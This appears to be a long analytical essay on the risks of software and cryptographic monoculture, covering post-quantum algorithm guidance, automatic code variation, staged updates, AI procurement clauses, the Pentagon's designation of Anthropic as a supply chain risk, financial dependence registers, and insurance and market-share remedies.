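The NSA sets the rules for American national security systems, such as military command networks. Its *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (2024) lists ML-KEM-1024 and ML-DSA-87, the largest versions of the two lattice standards, for general use. The FAQ, which predates NIST's choice of HQC, rules out SLH-DSA entirely and says the agency has no current plans to add later NIST standards.

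The suite makes one useful exception by letting suppliers sign software and firmware, the built-in software of a device, with two older hash-based methods, LMS and XMSS. If somebody broke the lattice methods, a device that checks updates with LMS could still recognise and install a genuine update that replaces them. The suite also permits devices to rely on ML-DSA for everything, and those devices couldn't trust the update. LMS and XMSS need careful handling because each has a limited supply of one-time keys, and using a key twice can let an attacker forge signatures.

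The NSA argues that adding algorithms to the list would generally make it harder for systems to work together. It also objects to hybrids, which combine two algorithms so that an attacker has to break both. It says that hybrids make products more complex, and that more security products fail because of mistakes in their code or settings than because of a weakness in the algorithm. That is a sensible point about how often failures happen, but a broken algorithm affects every product that uses it, while a coding mistake usually affects only one.

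On 30 November 2026, cryptographers gave new reasons to take that risk seriously. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes a quantum attack that Anthropic found on some module-lattice problems. The attack gets harder much more slowly than expected as one measure of the lattice's size increases. It is no practical threat to ML-KEM or ML-DSA, because breaking even their smallest versions would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, much more than previously known attacks need. Both schemes also reach their higher security levels by increasing a different measure of size.

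The attack exploits the extra structure that makes these lattices efficient, and Anthropic found no improved attacks on mainstream systems that lack it. The Cryptography Incident Review Group expects someone to improve the attack soon, but doesn't know whether that will matter in practice. It recommends continuing the move to the new standards, using hybrids, and standardising more varied designs "even at some cost in efficiency".

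### The advice of 2 December 2026

Two days later, the NSA (2026) advised owners and suppliers of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said that AI companies had told the government about discoveries that weaken some cryptography now in use, without naming which. It asked organisations to list the cryptography they use, require its algorithm suite in purchases, and prioritise firmware signatures, which may be impossible to change after a device is sold. It also asked for enough memory and processing power to run different algorithms later, but named no backup algorithm.

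Two engineers read the NSA's technical advisory differently. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of today's internet traffic, are broken or much weaker than people thought. In the advisory, the NSA tells organisations to look for elliptic curves other than two larger ones, but still accepts RSA, an older method, for some purposes. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, replies that the NSA had already specified the larger curves and RSA in earlier guidance, so the list would probably look the same without a new attack. Hurst's objection is good, but moving quickly makes sense under either reading.

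The internet had a common cause of failure before this advice, because a large quantum computer could break both RSA and elliptic curves with the same method. Replacing them with ML-KEM and ML-DSA greatly reduces the risk, but most systems will then depend on one kind of mathematics for both secrecy and signatures, so a single discovery could still affect nearly everyone.

The push also affects systems it doesn't bind. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. The advice is voluntary for everyone else, but *Rust, Post-Quantum Cryptography, and You* (Rust Foundation, 2026) says Rust projects began speeding up their own move the next day. By 4 December, the servers that deliver packages from crates.io preferred post-quantum connections where users' software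 supported them.

Buyers may also have few products to choose from. R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) counts only 16 post-quantum implementations that had the certification federal buyers need as of September. If agencies rush to buy from the same few suppliers, a coding mistake in one product could affect many of them, which would weaken the NSA's argument about where failures come from.

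The most encouraging change, which Valsorda notes, is that the advisory lets organisations use a common hybrid of ML-KEM and an elliptic curve called X25519, contrary to the NSA's earlier preference. The hybrid stays secure if an ordinary computer can break only one of the two. But a large quantum computer would break X25519, leaving only ML-KEM. If Valsorda is right about 256-bit curves, X25519 may not add much protection against ordinary computers either.

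A hybrid of ML-KEM and HQC would protect better against a breakthrough than using ML-KEM alone or splitting organisations between the two. Suppose each algorithm independently has a 2% chance of being broken in the next ten years. With ML-KEM alone, everyone faces a 2% chance of exposure. If half of organisations use each algorithm, the average risk is still 2%, though breaking one algorithm exposes only half of them. If everyone uses the hybrid, an attacker would have to break both algorithms, so the chance of exposure falls to 0.04%.

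Using ML-KEM and HQC together also protects old messages. Attackers can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once they have a way to. If organisations switch to HQC only after someone breaks ML-KEM, the switch protects new messages but not the recorded ones. Switching late is less of a problem for signatures, because organisations can stop accepting the old ones.

### Automatic variation

Computers can also vary each copy of a program automatically, as the Air Force workshop recommended. The most common method, address-space layout randomisation, loads parts of a program at unpredictable places in memory each time it starts, so an attacker has to guess where they are.

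The number of possible memory positions matters a great deal. In 2004, Shacham and colleagues attacked a web server on a 32-bit Linux system that had 65,536 possible positions. The server restarted with the same layout after each wrong guess, and the attack succeeded in 216 seconds on average. A typical 64-bit Linux system has at least 4,096 times as many positions for shared libraries. At the same speed, the attack would take about ten days and crash the server more than 100 million times, so the server's operators should notice it.

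Randomisation adds little overhead and works without any action by users, so nearly all modern operating systems use it. Since 2017, OpenBSD has also reshuffled the parts of its kernel for each start. Compilers can randomise programs too, by inserting do-nothing instructions at random places. Homescu and colleagues reported in 2013 that this slowed programs by only about 1% if the compiler mostly avoided the most frequently run code.

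Variation of this kind can conflict with diverse double-compiling, which needs identical files. OpenBSD's approach avoids this conflict because everyone can download the same files and each computer can then shuffle its own copy.

AI can generate different versions of the same code. Galápagos, a tool Ron and colleagues described in 2024, uses a language model to rewrite parts of C programs, sometimes in other languages, and a mathematical checker to prove that each new version does the same thing as the original. The versions differed after compilation, and running them together protected programs against real bugs in the Clang compiler.

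The method also can't correct errors in the original program's logic, because the proof requires each version to behave the same way. If the original lets one customer read another's invoices, an equivalent version will too. Automatic variation would not have stopped Log4Shell or the React flaw, because neither depended on the program's memory layout. Asking a model to write a new program from the specification could remove the original's mistakes, but in the interceptor experiment, programs written separately by coding agents often failed on the same inputs.

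### Limits on simultaneous change

Organisations that use the same product can avoid updating it at the same time. In a staged release, a supplier sends an update to a small group first, checks for problems, and then widens the group. If CrowdStrike had first sent its faulty file to only 1% of the 8.5 million devices it crashed, and stopped there, about 85,000 would have failed. After the outage, CrowdStrike introduced staged releases for these files and gave customers more control over when they receive them. Cloudflare promised stricter staging for configuration changes after its two outages in late 2025.

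Suppose a supplier sends 500 updates a year and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of crashing every customer. The yearly chance of a total failure is then about 5%. If staging catches 95% of bad updates, that chance falls to about 0.25%. This is a twentyfold reduction for this kind of failure, well above the sevenfold reduction needed in the firewall example at *a* = 2.

Staging works best for failures that are common and appear quickly. If a bug affects one machine in 10,000, there is about a 90% chance that it won't affect any machine in a first group of 1,000. Staging also wouldn't have caught the back door in M.E.Doc, which did no visible harm for weeks.

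Customers can impose their own delay by pinning versions or setting a waiting period for new packages. The JavaScript package manager pnpm added a waiting-period setting in September 2025. If everybody waited three days, though, fewer people would notice a malicious release in that time. Automatic scanners can find much of the malware without real users, but not all of it. Companies could reduce this problem by choosing different waiting periods.

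To prepare for a provider outage, a company can set up its software to send requests to a second provider's model when the first doesn't respond. The switch needs regular testing because the second model may format answers differently, misuse a tool that the first handled well, or refuse some requests. Sending the second model a small share of normal work all year would reveal most of these problems before an outage.

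The gain from a second provider depends mostly on what the two providers share. If each is unavailable 0.5% of the time, a company with one provider is without service for about 44 hours a year. With two independent providers, both would be down at once for only about 13 minutes a year. If a tenth of each provider's downtime comes from a shared cause, such as the same cloud supplier, this rises to about four and a half hours. That is still far less than 44 hours, but a third provider with the same cloud supplier would hardly reduce the downtime further.

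A backup that runs the same software can fail for the same reason as the original. In August 2023, Britain's air traffic control service received a flight plan containing two waypoints with the same name, and the system that processes flight plans shut itself down. The backup ran the same program on the same plan, and both systems had shut down within about 20 seconds. The disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers.

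### Which method to use

The five methods differ widely in cost and in the failures they prevent.

| Method | Main cost | What it helps against | What it misses | Skill needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several live implementations | A team for each program, and joint testing | A bug or bad release in one program | Mistakes in shared specifications or settings | Expert developers and operators who can coordinate |
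| A second compiler as a check | One extra compiler and repeated builds | Hidden code in a compiler | Bugs in the compiler's source code | A few specialists |
| A standardised backup | Years of research, more data and spare computing power | A breakthrough against the main algorithm | Coding mistakes, and recorded messages if the backup wasn't in use | Cryptographers to design it, ordinary engineers to switch |
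| Automatic variation | Usually a small loss of speed | Attacks that depend on memory layout | Logic flaws, bad updates and many crashes | Compiler and operating-system developers |
| Limits on simultaneous change | Slower fixes, and a second supplier for fallback | Bad updates and provider outages | Old flaws and slow-acting malware | Ordinary operations staff |

Most companies should start by limiting simultaneous changes. Staged updates and pinned versions require no new product, and they would have greatly reduced the harm from CrowdStrike's faulty file and from both attacks on LiteLLM. Running several implementations at once is much harder to justify for an ordinary business application, whose requirements change every month. It suits infrastructure that does a small, well-defined job for a great many people, such as the root servers.

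A company can benefit from a backup algorithm or a checked compiler without having its own cryptographers or compiler experts, because outside experts can do the work once for everyone. But the company needs equipment that can use the results. A factory controller with no spare memory may be unable to run HQC even after NIST finishes the standard.

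## Procurement, oversight and funding rules that preserve choice

What a buyer asks for before signing a contract largely determines whether a factory controller has spare memory for a backup algorithm, or whether an agency can change AI models in a month. Large buyers can therefore keep alternatives open without a new law. Regulators and funders can do things that no single buyer can, such as counting how many banks rely on the same model or paying for a second compiler.

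### Three ways to write the same clause

Suppose a city is buying software to control its traffic lights and wants to avoid memory errors. Its contract could specify a tool, a category of tools or a result.

| What the clause names | Sample wording |
|---|---|
| A tool | "The supplier shall write all new code in Rust." |
| A category | "The supplier shall write all new code in a memory-safe language." |
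| A result | "No input may cause the product to use memory that the program was not given or has given back. The supplier shall explain what prevents this in every part of the product, including parts that others wrote, and shall let an independent tester check." |

Three suppliers bid. One offers a new Rust program that relies on an old C library, another offers a Java program, and the third offers C++ on CHERI chips. The tool clause allows only the Rust bid, and the category clause allows Rust and Java. The result clause could allow all three, but each supplier would have more to prove. The Rust supplier would have to protect or replace the C library, the Java supplier would have to account for the C++ in Java's runtime, and the CHERI supplier would have to show that its system also prevents use-after-free errors.

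A result clause is also the most expensive kind to check. A city employee can confirm in minutes that new code is in Rust, but nobody can test a program on every possible input, so the city needs an expert to judge the supplier's explanation. A city without one would probably hire consultants, and they might reuse a template that automatically passes Rust, much as American banks' consultants did with endpoint detection. The result clause would then work like a tool clause. A standards body could reduce this risk by publishing a list of several kinds of evidence that buyers should accept.

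None of these clauses covers what happens after a memory-safe program stops itself. The city could add a clause requiring the lights to switch to a fixed timetable within a second if the software stops for any reason. That would do more to limit a simultaneous failure than any choice of programming language, and the city could easily test it by cutting power to the computer running the software.

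### What American agencies must ask AI suppliers for

The US government already favours results over named tools when it buys AI. Memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), "strongly encouraged" agencies to describe the performance they want and warned them about "significant and costly dependencies on a single vendor". It covers contracts that agencies put out to bid from 30 September 2025, and extensions of older contracts after that date.

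Its wording is firmer for contracts than for requests for bids. Agencies "should" generally tell bidders that they want to avoid lock-in, but their contracts "must" include terms that address it, such as help with moving to another supplier, portable data and models, rights to code produced under the contract, and clear prices. Agencies must also be able to test the system regularly with their own data, which the supplier shouldn't be able to see. This testing matters for switching because an agency that relies on its supplier's tests has no good way to compare that supplier with a rival.

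The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges many purchases for other agencies, has since written a standard clause for large language models. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the clause took effect on 19 October 2026 as a deviation from GSA's usual rules, with formal rulemaking to follow. The law firm Wiley Rein notes in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that the clause overrides conflicting terms of service, so a supplier can't undo it with a click-through agreement.

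The most useful part for switching covers models that a supplier withdraws. The supplier must use "reasonable efforts" to give the agency at least 30 days for a major version, or 15 for a minor one, to try the successor while the old model still works (Zava, 2026, *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*). The agency can also run its own automated tests on the system as its staff use it. A supplier that resells another company's model only has to pass on that company's notice within five business days and do its best to arrange access to the successor.

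In a current example from Zava, Anthropic told developers on 30 September that it would retire one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November. That 61 days' notice is enough for a 30-day trial if the buyer has tests ready, but a buyer that has to write them first may well use up the whole period.

The cost of removing a model can still discourage an agency from leaving a supplier. If the government ends a contract because the supplier broke its terms, the clause caps the supplier's liability for that cost at 25% of the order's value. On a $2 million order with a removal cost of $900,000, the agency would pay at least $400,000.

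The two texts also leave large gaps. M-25-22 doesn't apply to intelligence agencies or to AI in national security systems. Neither text normally covers AI that contractors use only for their own work. If a contractor used a coding assistant to write an agency's new tax system, the lock-in terms normally wouldn't apply to the assistant, even though its default choices would end up in the agency's software. M-25-22 does suggest that agencies consider asking contractors to disclose such use, which would at least let agencies count how often it happens.

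Both texts address lock-in, not monoculture. Fifty agencies could each negotiate excellent exit terms and still all choose the same model, and neither text requires anyone to count how many agencies use each model. GSA's discounts may push agencies toward the same suppliers. In 2025 GSA arranged for agencies to get ChatGPT and Claude for a dollar each. M-25-22 warns of exclusive discounts that concentrate spending on one supplier or group of suppliers, and smaller rivals would find it hard to match a nearly free product. Such offers are also temporary. Robles (2026), in *GSA unveils new, token-based OneGov discount with OpenAI*, reports that OpenAI moved from a flat fee to charging by use in September 2026.

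Terms meant to protect agencies can also reduce their choice by driving suppliers away. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to the June draft of the GSA clause, partly because it might have excluded open-source AI. The final version exempts fully open models from having to meet its rules on foreign control through the contractor. To qualify, a developer must publish the training data as well as the model, which very few do. Open-weight models don't get the same exemption.

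The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, welcomed many of the changes but said that several areas could still keep technology companies out of the public market (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah'*). Large suppliers can spread the cost of compliance over many contracts, so a long clause probably deters small suppliers most.

### When a buyer loses a model supplier

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Eight months later, the Pentagon ordered the company's products removed from its systems.

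The dispute was over Anthropic's terms for Claude, which ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted permission for all lawful uses and set a deadline of 27 February 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts what happened next, based on the court's opinion. Anthropic refused on 26 February, and on 3 March the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, formally determined that using Claude in Pentagon systems was a significant supply chain risk. On 6 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave staff at most 180 days to remove it. President Trump had also told other federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, in what the law firm Burr's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* called a "very public breakup".

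The Pentagon argued that it couldn't rely on a supplier that might alter Claude to stop it from doing work the military considered lawful and necessary. Anthropic said the designation was arbitrary, unconstitutional and beyond the Pentagon's authority. It challenged the Pentagon in two courts because the Pentagon had used two separate legal powers.

The courts reached different results on the two designations. In August, a federal judge in California found one to be "unlawful retaliation" and saw no meaningful threat to national security in Anthropic's products (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The second ruling lets the Pentagon continue removing Claude and bar it from defence contractors' work for the department (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court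 says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). This suggests that the removal was still going on after the 180-day deadline of 2 September. Anthropic said it disagreed with the ruling and was considering further review.

Whichever court was right, a buyer in this position has to find out where it uses the model. A list of contracts isn't enough, because some uses will be inside other companies' products, such as a coding assistant that lets people choose between models. The buyer then has to pick a replacement, test it on real work, get security approval and retrain staff.

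Suppose a department has 60 applications that call the same model, and a team needs three weeks to move each one to another model and test it. Four teams would take 45 weeks. To finish within 180 days, which is just under 26 weeks, the department would need seven teams. If it had already tried a second model on each application and a team needed only a week to finish each move, four teams would be done in 15 weeks.

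Contract terms would have helped less than this preparation. M-25-22 exempts national security systems, and the GSA clause's trial period applies when a supplier replaces its own model, not when a buyer bans the supplier. The clause also lets the government suspend a model at any time. Agency staff and the public who depend on them may get no more warning than they would in an outage.

A ban also acts like a common-cause failure. The Pentagon's order removed the same model from many offices and contractors on one schedule, even though nothing in the model had broken. The Pentagon would reply that keeping a supplier it distrusts in its systems was more dangerous than removing it, and the appeals court found ample support for its concern. But future suppliers may now hesitate to sell to the government on unusual terms, or at all, and the government needs several willing suppliers if it wants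 several independent models.

### Counting who depends on whom

Financial regulators have done the most to examine dependence across a whole industry. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. These firms must keep a register of their technology contracts, consider whether a new contract would make them too dependent on one supplier, and have exit plans for critical services.

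European supervisors use the registers to decide which suppliers are critical to the financial system. They look at how many important firms use a supplier, what they use it for, and how easily they could replace it. In November 2025, the supervisors published their first list of 19 suppliers, which included Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP and Bloomberg, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

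Supervisors can still partly oversee some AI models, because Google and Microsoft are on the list and many banks get models through a cloud company. But a supervisor who checks that Amazon's data centres can survive a power cut won't learn whether a model update has made the fraud checks of a hundred banks miss the same transactions. The law doesn't exclude model companies, so supervisors could add them to the list if enough banks come to rely on them for critical work.

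Their powers over listed suppliers are modest. They can inspect a supplier, recommend changes and fine it for withholding information, but not for rejecting the advice. As a last resort, national authorities can make a bank suspend its use of the supplier. Doing this to many banks at once could cause the simultaneous disruption the authorities were trying to prevent, so this power is hard to use against the largest suppliers.

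Britain's regime for "critical third parties" also began in January 2025. The Treasury chooses which suppliers the regime covers, and the Bank of England and the financial regulators then set standards for those suppliers' services to financial firms. AI companies could be included, but a year later the Treasury had not chosen any suppliers, and a parliamentary committee urged it to act on AI and cloud companies.

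In 2024, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the largest economies, named dependence on a few AI suppliers as a risk. It also warned that banks using similar models might make similar decisions in a crisis. In October 2025, it looked at how authorities could monitor these risks and found that most were at an early stage of doing so and lacked good data.

Regulators need to count the AI models behind products as well as the direct suppliers. Suppose ten banks each buy fraud detection from a different supplier, and eight of the products run on the same model. Each supplier would serve 10% of the banks, but the one model would serve 80%. DORA's registers cover important subcontractors behind critical services, so European supervisors could probably spot this. Detecting that two different models make the same mistakes would be much harder, because it takes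 tests like the interceptor experiment.

The costs fall mainly on firms, which have to fill in the registers, and on listed suppliers, which pay fees for their supervision. These rules apply only to the financial sector, and nobody keeps a comparable register of the software that hospitals or water companies run.

### Public money for registries and second programs

Markets tend to underfund second implementations because the benefits are spread so widely that nobody gains enough to pay for one. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, a public body that funds open-source software, has tried to make up part of the shortfall. In 2024, it committed €686,400 to modernising FreeBSD, one of the few free alternatives to Linux for running servers.

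Such grants are small compared with the damage that shared failures can do. Five engineers at $200,000 each would cost $1 million a year. They would be worth the money if they maintained an alternative that reduced the yearly chance of a $5 billion failure by 0.02 percentage points, or one in 5,000. Nobody can measure a change that small, so a funder has to consider instead whether anyone uses the alternative for real work, whether it could take over within days, and how much code it shares with the main program. Shared code counts against gccrs, which plans to reuse Rust's borrow checker and standard library.

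Funding package registries makes a shared component safer instead of adding an alternative. There is a strong case for it even if monoculture isn't a concern. In September 2025, organisations behind several major registries said in a joint statement that they relied on a small number of donors, while companies that generated enormous traffic on the registries often paid nothing. Governments could pay for checks on new packages, and registries could charge their heaviest commercial users.

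Public funding can bring unwelcome conditions, however. In October 2025, the Python Software Foundation, which runs PyPI, withdrew its application for a $1.5 million US government grant to develop automatic checks for malicious packages. Reviewers had recommended the project, but the terms banned certain diversity programmes across the whole foundation, and the government could have reclaimed money already spent. That was a serious risk for an organisation with a budget of about $5 million a year. A registry with several funders in different countries can turn down such a grant without closing.

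### What insurers and courts can do

Insurers could charge companies for the shared risk they create, but they often limit their own exposure instead. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients that all use the same firewall, and each would lose $1 million if it failed. If the chance of failure is 0.5% a year, the average yearly loss is $5,000 per client. But to pay every client at once, the insurer needs access to $1 billion. If keeping that money available costs 5% a year, each client has to pay another $50,000 a year, ten times the average loss.

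If the clients were split among ten independent products that were just as safe, $200 million would cover two failures in the same year, and the extra charge would fall to $10,000. Pricing policies this way would give clients a good reason to choose less common products, but the insurer would need to know what software every client runs, and what their suppliers and their suppliers' suppliers run.

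An insurer can much more easily cap its payments for shared events. In this example, a limit of $200,000 per client would also reduce the extra charge to $10,000, but clients would then bear most of the loss. Real policies have similar limits. Parametrix, which models outages for insurers, estimated that the CrowdStrike outage cost the largest American companies, apart from Microsoft, $5.4 billion, and that insurance would cover only 10 to 20% of it. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has also required its insurers to exclude some losses from state-backed attacks, including those that badly damage a country's ability to function. A government could agree to cover the most extreme losses and, in return, require insurers to report which suppliers their clients share.

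Liability would put more of the cost on suppliers. Delta Air Lines sued CrowdStrike for about $500 million over the outage. CrowdStrike argued that its contract with Delta limited any damages to a few million. In May 2025, a Georgia judge let most of the case go ahead. From 9 December 2026, EU countries must apply a new product liability law that treats software as a product, but only individuals can claim under it, not companies such as airlines or banks.

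Liability also works badly for the largest failures. The small company behind M.E.Doc could never have paid for the $10 billion of damage from NotPetya, so the threat of a lawsuit would have had limited effect on it. If lawmakers required suppliers to insure against such losses, only the few that could afford the premiums might stay in the market.

### The case against diversity rules

The strictest option is a limit on market share, like the 50% cap that the 2003 paper proposed for operating systems. In the firewall example, the cap would move 500 of the 1,000 organisations from the shared product to another one. If the other product has a 5% yearly risk, the average number of victims rises from 5 to 27.5, and the chance of losing at least half of the organisations rises from 0.5% to about 5.5%. Even at *a* = 3, where simultaneous failures count most, damage rises by about 40%. The cap reduces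 damage only if the second product's risk is below about 3.4% at *a* = 3, or about 1.5% at *a* = 2.

A guaranteed share also gives the weaker supplier less reason to improve, because some of its customers have to stay however bad the product gets. South Korea's banking programs also had guaranteed customers, and their quality was poor.

If each organisation had to run two products itself, it would also have to train staff and test updates for both. Small organisations would suffer most, because a town with two IT workers can't spare an expert for each product.

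Fixed shares would be particularly harmful in a market that changes as fast as the one for coding assistants. A quota set just before Claude Code's rise would have protected the tools developers were leaving and held back the newcomer. A company could also have easily met the quota on paper by buying three assistants that run on the same model.

These are good reasons to reject general quotas. They are much weaker reasons to reject rules that make switching easier, because under those rules an organisation can keep using the best product as long as it remains the best. The table sets out what each option involves.

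| Option | Who acts | What they must measure | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result-based clauses | Buyers | Which code the protection covers, and what happens after a crash | Expert evaluators | Consultants turn the result into a list of approved tools |
| Exit and testing terms | Buyers | Time to move real work to another supplier | A test suite and trial runs | The supplier or government acts faster than the buyer can move |
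| Registers of dependence | Regulators | Critical services that share a model or cloud | Reporting by every firm | The register misses what lies behind each product |
| Public funding | Governments and large users | Whether the alternative could take over | Salaries for years | Grants stop or carry harmful conditions |
| Insurance pricing | Insurers | Suppliers that clients have in common | Higher premiums for popular products | Insurers exclude shared losses instead |
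| Market-share caps | Legislators | Shares of each underlying component | Worse products and extra training | Weak suppliers survive and newcomers can't grow |

Exit terms and result-based clauses have the strongest case, since they save money even if no large failure ever happens. Registers are also worthwhile despite the objections, provided regulators ask for a few useful facts about critical services rather than a form for every program. Funding an alternative is worth continuing only while the alternative improves or stays good. Insurance pricing can't do much without better data.

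A narrower quota makes sense for a few critical services. American procurement law already lets an agency exclude its usual supplier from a contract to keep a second one in business. The Air Force did something similar in 1984, when it began splitting its fighter-engine orders between General Electric and Pratt & Whitney, two capable companies that then competed for each year's share. The Pentagon later cancelled a second engine for the F-35 after spending about $3 billion on it, judging that the benefits didn't justify the remaining cost. For software, an agency could pay a second supplier to handle 10% of the work, test every year whether it could take over the rest, and hold a new competition if it couldn't.
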